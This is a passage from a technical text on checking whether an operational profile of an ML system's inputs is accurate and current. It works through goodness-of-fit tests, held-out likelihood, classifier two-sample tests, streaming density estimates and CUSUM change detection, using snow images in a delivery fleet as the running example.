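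Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that evidence about the models limits the result more than evidence about use, at least for this range of shares. But both the profile and the range were declared, not estimated from a log. If the share could lie anywhere from 0 to about 0.65, the two kinds of evidence would limit the result equally.

The small number of substances is a better reason to agree with them. When they counted each of the nine substances once, instead of treating every repeated run as new evidence, the interval with the fixed profile became 0.048 to 0.407, and knowing the profile better would hardly narrow it.

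### Testing a profile on new demands

All these bounds rely on limits that could be wrong, so the assessor should test the profile on demands not used to fit it. For video, that again means testing on whole trips, preferably later ones.

The simplest test compares predicted and observed counts in groups of cells. If the profile predicts $E_g$ new demands in group $g$ and $O_g$ arrive, the usual measure is Pearson's statistic, $\sum_g (O_g - E_g)^2/E_g$. Its standard reference values assume that demands are independent, that each group has at least about five expected demands, and that the prediction has no sampling error. When the fitting log is no larger than the new one, the test therefore has to allow for sampling error in both logs.

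Large groups can hide errors. In the earlier example of a stripe five cells wide, the kernel density estimate gave the stripe a probability of 2.5%, but the true figure was 11.8%. Among 1,000 new demands, a group that matches the stripe would contain about 118 instead of the predicted 25, far more than chance would explain. A group ten times as wide would contain about 280 instead of 252, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The assessor should choose the groups before looking at the new data. Grouping by failure probability makes the test sensitive to the errors that matter most.

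Even a well-chosen group gives little information about a rare cell. Suppose the profile gives snow a probability of 0.01% and the truth is 0.1%. If the failure probability in snow is 0.5, the fleet's true failure probability is nearly twice the figure calculated from the profile. In 1,000 new demands, the profile predicts an average of 0.1 snow images, and the true average is one. A test with a false-alarm rate below 5% can reject the profile only if at least two snow images appear, so it detects the error only 26% of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time takes about 6,300 demands.

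*Held-out log-likelihood* is the average logarithm of the probability that the profile assigns to each new demand's cell, or of the density at that demand. A higher average is better. It works well for comparing two profiles, such as kernel density estimates with different bandwidths, but a single value doesn't show whether a profile is good enough.

It also weights errors in the profile differently than the failure probability does. A profile that puts dry days at 60% instead of 62% and rainy days at 33% instead of 31% loses 0.0009 per demand on average. One that puts snow at 0.01% instead of 0.1% loses a similar amount, 0.0014, but changes the fleet's failure probability more than 50 times as much. After 1,000 demands, the snow loss is also smaller than its standard error of 0.0023.

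A single new demand in a cell with an estimated probability of zero makes the score minus infinity. This is an appropriate penalty for the zero estimate, but it hides how accurate the rest of the profile is. Scores for latent densities also depend on the encoder, so the assessor can use them to compare two density estimates in the same latent space but not two encoders.

The remaining test trains a classifier to tell simulated demands from real ones, as in density-ratio estimation. The assessor draws the simulated demands from the fitted profile and mixes them with an equal number of real held-out ones. The best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. An accuracy of 60% on fresh examples therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the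 profile is right or that the classifier is too weak to find the difference.

The classifier can again miss errors in rare cells. If snow makes up 1% of real demands but 0.1% of simulated ones, and the profile is otherwise perfect, no classifier can be right more than 50.45% of the time. With 10,000 test examples the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the difference is too small to detect, although it adds 0.0045 to the fleet's failure probability. For images, the classifier is more likely to succeed too easily, as with density ratios, because it can recognize decoded images by their blur. Comparing a few meaningful features is again better.

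New demands from the same source also have the same gaps as the original data. A profile fitted to images that a vehicle uploads after hard braking may match later uploads perfectly and still misrepresent ordinary driving.

Zhao proposes judging a profile by whether it helps predict outcomes in later operation, and using controlled studies with known risks to check that the stated intervals contain the true value as often as they should. The assessor cares most about outcomes, but observing them requires labels, and a correct total can result from two errors that cancel out. It therefore makes sense to test the weights separately first.

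### When use changes

A profile that passes every test can go out of date. Dong and colleagues suggest two remedies, a density updated from the data stream and a change-point detector, but did not try either.

A simple streaming estimate shrinks the old density slightly each time a demand $X_t$ arrives and adds a new bump:

$$\hat f_t(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\hat f_{t-1}(x) + \frac{\gamma}{h^d}\,K\!\left(\frac{x - X_t}{h}\right).$$

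The constant $\gamma$ determines how quickly old demands lose their influence. With $\gamma = 0.001$, demands from before a change still carry half of the total weight after about 700 new ones. The estimate is as precise as one from roughly 2,000 equally weighted demands. A cell with a probability of 0.1% would appear twice on average in a sample of that size, so the relative error of its estimated probability is about 70%. A smaller $\gamma$ would reduce that error, but the estimate would respond more slowly to changes in common cells. The assessor could weight recent demands more heavily for common conditions and use the full log for rare ones.

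A change-point detector raises an alarm instead of adjusting the profile gradually. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a standard method, compares the current profile $p$ with a specific alternative $q$. For each new demand, it adds $\ln(q_i/p_i)$ to a running total, where $i$ is the cell the demand fell in. It resets the total to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

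Suppose the alternative is that snow has risen from 0.1% to 1% of images. Each snow image adds 2.3 and each other image subtracts 0.009. With a threshold of 10, false alarms occur on average no more than once in 22,000 images, and a real change takes roughly 700 images to detect. About seven of those show snow, and the model misclassifies three or four of them before the alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

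The method works best for changes that someone has anticipated. A gradual drift may never look like a sudden change, and a new kind of demand that falls into an existing cell does not change the counts. Repeating an ordinary test cannot replace a proper detector, because a weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Zhao also warns that continuous monitoring needs rules that allow for repeated decisions.

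Zhao's proposal of November 2026 builds on the dated profile, which lists its gaps and the events that trigger an update. The profile also includes its uncertainty, and where exact frequencies are hard to defend, intervals or a set of plausible profiles can replace them. Light monitoring continues between updates, and full acceptance testing is repeated only after a material change. The record also lists the versions of the system and of the procedure for judging failures, because updating either can change the measured failure probability even if use stays the same.

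Zhao illustrates the resulting decision with a hypothetical customer-support service whose probability of a serious failure per conversation must be at most 2.5%. The estimated probability is 1.8%, but its 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance.

Zhao does not specify how to set the triggers. One way is to work backwards from the claim. If the claim is that the delivery fleet's failure probability is at most 0.002, and the cells without snow contribute 0.0006, the claim fails once snow exceeds 0.28% of images. The profile's entry for snow would record that the log contained none, that the 95% upper limit was 0.3%, and that the claim needs review above 0.28%. Since the upper limit already exceeds the trigger, supporting the claim would require a longer log or a classifier that recognizes snowy signs better.
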